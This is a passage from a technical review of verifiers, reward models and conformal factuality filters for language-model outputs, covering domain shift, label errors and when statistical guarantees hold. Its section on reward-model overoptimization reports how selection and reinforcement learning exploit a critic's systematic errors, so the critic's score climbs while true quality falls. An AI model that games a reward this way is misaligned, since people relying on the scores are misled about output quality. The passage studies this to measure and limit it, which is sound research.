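*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) generalises the result, showing that the loss from imperfect verification depends jointly on the critic's error rates and on how well the generator covers the good answers. Checking the same answer several times may not help much either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verdicts are not independent, so a critic that misses an error once may well miss it again.

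### New generators and new subjects

A new subject can change how often the critic accepts valid and invalid outputs, as well as the base rate. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a small BERT model to find answers in a passage, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from an unfamiliar dataset. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% on the unfamiliar questions.

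The table shows how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

| Score used to decide whether to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 48.2% |
| Critic trained on SQuAD | 53.7% |
| Critic trained on SQuAD and a different unfamiliar dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

The critic was a simple classifier that used the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Without those probabilities, the share of questions answered fell from 56.1% to 24.6%, so the critic was mostly correcting the model's likelihood. Its advantage over likelihood nearly disappeared when all the questions came from one source, even an unfamiliar one. Likelihood ranked answers from one source about as well as the critic did, but the same probability corresponded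 to different levels of accuracy across sources.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detectors and benchmarks, conclude that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on familiar data but less able to handle new models, subjects and definitions of error. They do not measure this, but the narrow commonsense critics and the probes in *PARALLAX* fit the pattern, since most of them failed on other datasets. However, Kamath and colleagues' critic did better on unfamiliar questions after training on a second source, and Vera's large and varied training set also helped. Training on a single source is therefore probably a bigger problem than training on many labels.

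*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that a learned component can help a confidence score work in new domains. It compares two versions of a score, one with a learned first stage and one that starts from token probabilities. The learned version was better calibrated on unfamiliar languages and subjects. The version that starts from token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities themselves when the kind of mathematics changed.

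A critic's error rates can differ greatly even between sets of mathematical proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measures how many invalid proofs a verifier can reject while rejecting at most 10% of the valid ones. All three methods below use gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Method | Putnam competition | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 43.3% |
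| Vote over several verdicts | 45.5% | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| OSVerify, the paper's method | 77.9% | 84.7% | 60.8% |

If half of the proofs were valid and OSVerify kept 90% of the valid ones, its precision would be 80% on the Putnam problems, 85% on H2V and 70% on FirstProof-Eval. These differences remain even though the researchers applied the 10% limit on rejected valid proofs to each set separately. A single threshold for all three could do worse. On the Putnam problems, no method could reject any invalid proofs without also rejecting at least one valid proof.

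### Searching for the highest score

A critic's rare errors matter more when a user picks the highest-scoring output than when the user accepts anything above a threshold. Suppose one output in 10,000 is invalid but scores higher than any valid output. A test on 1,000 random outputs would miss this flaw about 90% of the time. The chance of picking such an output is 1% when a user takes the best of 100 outputs and 63% when they take the best of 10,000.

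Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of selection affects quality. Their critics were reward models, trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores instead of people. They trained smaller critics, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used these critics to select another model's responses or to train that model.

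As selection became stronger, the true score rose and then fell, while the critic's own score kept rising. For the best of n responses, the true score followed this curve:

true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from the generator's usual output, and α and β depend on the critic. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score would be 0.83 with 10 responses, peak at 1.00 with about 150, and fall to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

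Reinforcement learning against the critic produced a similar rise and fall:

true score = d(α − β ln d)

Here, d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much training has changed the model's output distribution. The two values of d are a poor basis for comparing the methods, because reinforcement learning changes the distribution much more for the same gain.

Larger critics and more labels raised the true score, but critics of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Selection improved larger generators less, but did not exploit the critic's errors more. Simple random noise in the critic's scores would slow the rise in the true score but could not make it fall, at least under the assumptions Gao and colleagues analyse. The fall therefore suggests systematic errors in the critics.

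These curves measure agreement with another reward model, not validity, and the constants would differ for another task. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier showed a similar decline on real mathematics problems, becoming less accurate when choosing from more than 400 solutions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on preferences, without a separate critic. That study used GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

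It is less clear how the curve depends on the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number but found no explicit law for its effect. A user therefore can't calculate in advance how many labels a planned search needs. The safest check is to label some of the outputs that the search actually selects, because random outputs contain too few of the errors that the search tends to select.

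### Errors in the labels

Selection also favours statements with errors that the critic has learned from its labels to accept. If raters consistently overlook a type of error, the critic will tend to accept it, and a test with labels from the same raters will not show the problem. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found so many errors in crowd workers' earlier judgements of factual claims that they labelled their own data, using Google to check each claim.

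Labels can also be too strict. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 cases in which their critic confidently accepted an answer marked wrong. In one pair of datasets, 62% of these answers were valid alternatives or differed only slightly in which words they included, compared with 34% in another pair. For the first pair, raising the threshold to remove these "errors" would mostly remove good answers.

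People disagree even more about which words in an answer are wrong. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's markings on 154 answers with the words that most of the other annotators marked. The average F1 was 0.65 by character and 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector could therefore agree with the annotators as well as they agree with one another and still score low on exact boundaries.

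Many studies now use a language model to judge whether generated statements are valid. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, used GPT-3.5-Turbo both to answer medical questions and to judge whether reference answers supported its claims. Physicians wrote the reference answers for only 201 of the more than 4,800 questions in the original collection, and language models wrote many of the others. A critic that does well on these labels has learned to predict GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments, which may repeat the errors in its answers.

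Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors themselves, so they know where the errors are. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI had contractors add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI then trained critics to write comments on code, and contractors rated whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. Critics that found more real bugs also tended to invent more. Moving a threshold involves the same tradeoff, and someone has to check every false report.

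Later verifiers check the reported errors before rejecting an answer. DeepSeekMath-V2 does this with meta-verification, and OSVerify uses an error validator improved with reinforcement learning. The gains in the table of proofs suggest that the whole method helps, but the table does not show how much the validator contributes. Inserted errors may also differ from natural ones. *HALLMARK* includes 108 real citation errors but does not establish whether a tool's rank on synthetic errors predicts its rank on real ones.

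### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A user with some labelled answers can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto call their method conformal factuality. It filters individual claims within an answer, so that with a chosen probability, such as 80%, the filtered answer contains no false claims. It works with any score:

1. Collect n calibration prompts and have the model answer them.
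2. Split each answer into separate claims, score every claim and label it true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Keeping only claims above this value would remove every false claim from that answer.
4. Sort the n recorded values and choose the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, where α is the acceptable chance of failure and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
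5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the chosen value.

Suppose the recorded values for nine answers are 0, 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. For an 80% guarantee, α is 0.2, so the threshold is the value in position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. If a new answer has four claims with scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.40, the filter keeps the first two.

The guarantee assumes that the new answer comes from the same process as the other nine. The new answer also has a highest false score, though the user does not know it. Under this assumption, that score is equally likely to fall at any of the ten positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case a threshold of 0.70 removes all the answer's false claims. Ties can only raise the chance that all of them are removed.

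This argument requires the calibration and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Independent answers to prompts from the same source meet this condition. The argument does not require the critic to be accurate or the model to be calibrated.

A small calibration set still has drawbacks. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration answers, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. The guaranteed probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual probability for a particular threshold may be higher or lower. For an 80% target, its standard deviation is about 8 percentage points with 25 calibration answers and 1.3 points with 1,000, if no scores are tied.

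The guarantee applies to whole answers, so it differs from precision. A long answer fails if it keeps even one false claim. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how many of five other answers to the same prompt also contained it.

| Task | Gain in fully correct answers | Claims removed |
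|---|---|---|
| Biographies | from about 25% to 80% | about half |
| Search questions | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 15 points | about 10% |

### How a better score keeps more claims

The better the critic's scores, the more of an answer the filter keeps. In the worked example, suppose a better critic gives false claims lower scores, so that the eighth value falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If the new answer's scores stay the same, the filter keeps three claims instead of two, with the same 80% guarantee. Random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but the threshold would have to be so high that the filter would remove most true claims.

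Cherian and colleagues measured this effect on the medical answers. They combined four scores, including the probability the model assigned to a one-word verdict on its own claim, and chose the weights that kept the most claims. With a 90% guarantee, the filter kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% using only Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score.

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves that the share of claims the filter keeps approaches the share an ideal score would keep as the mean squared error of the estimated score shrinks. The theorem assumes that not too many claims have ideal scores very close to the threshold.

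When asked to rate claims from 0 to 1, language models use only a few values, so many claims tie and the user cannot set a precise threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) breaks the ties by adding a small random number to each score.

Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee holds on average over all prompts, so answers on some subjects can fall short of it. For example, if 80% of prompts are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people, filtered answers that are fully correct 95% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second are fully correct 90% of the time overall. Cherian and colleagues found such variation in biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for 8,516 names from Wikipedia.

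Their solution replaces the single threshold with a quantile regression, which uses a prompt's features to predict how high the threshold must be to succeed with the chosen probability. If the features only assign prompts to groups, the guarantee holds within each group. With this change, the filter removed more claims about people with rarely visited Wikipedia pages and fewer about famous people. The user must choose the groups in advance. The experiment counted a biography as acceptable if it had no more than three false claims.

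Cherian and colleagues also let the guarantee vary between prompts. For one question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Their method chooses the level for each prompt so that about 70% of claims survive, then reports that level to the user. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates.

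Reasoning needs a different rule because a correct step may be useless if the filter has removed an earlier step it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of dependent steps. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) includes calibration in the scorer's training so that the scorer learns to keep more claims.

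### When the guarantee fails

A new generator can break exchangeability. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some small models trained on inference still met the target, but they removed many more true claims and did not stay reliable when the generator changed again.

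Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by GPT-5-nano. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the number of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee, but it also made the threshold stricter, which left many more answers empty. This fix also requires the user to know roughly how common such claims will be.

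A larger scorer did not solve these problems. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well at keeping the information needed to answer the question. On biographies, a small inference model matched or beat scores from language models while using roughly a thirtieth of the computation per pass of gpt-oss-20b. All the scorers had reference texts to check against, so these results do not show that a small model can judge claims without a source.

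Conformal prediction's guarantee can fail even on the same model if the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. Conformal prediction returned a set of options that should include the right answer 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, with the models compressed to 4-bit precision and the temperature at 0.5, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used other settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%.

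These scores come directly from the model's probabilities, which change with temperature and compression. A critic that reads only the finished text may be less sensitive to these settings, though they can still change the text it judges. The effect also varied between models and datasets. Some mismatches did little harm, and others made the sets include the right answer more often than intended.

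A user who expects several settings can calibrate a threshold for each one and apply the most cautious threshold to all of them. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves the guarantee for every setting included in the calibration. However, it produces larger sets of options or, for a filter on claims, keeps fewer claims. The user needs new labelled answers for any unforeseen setting, generator or subject.
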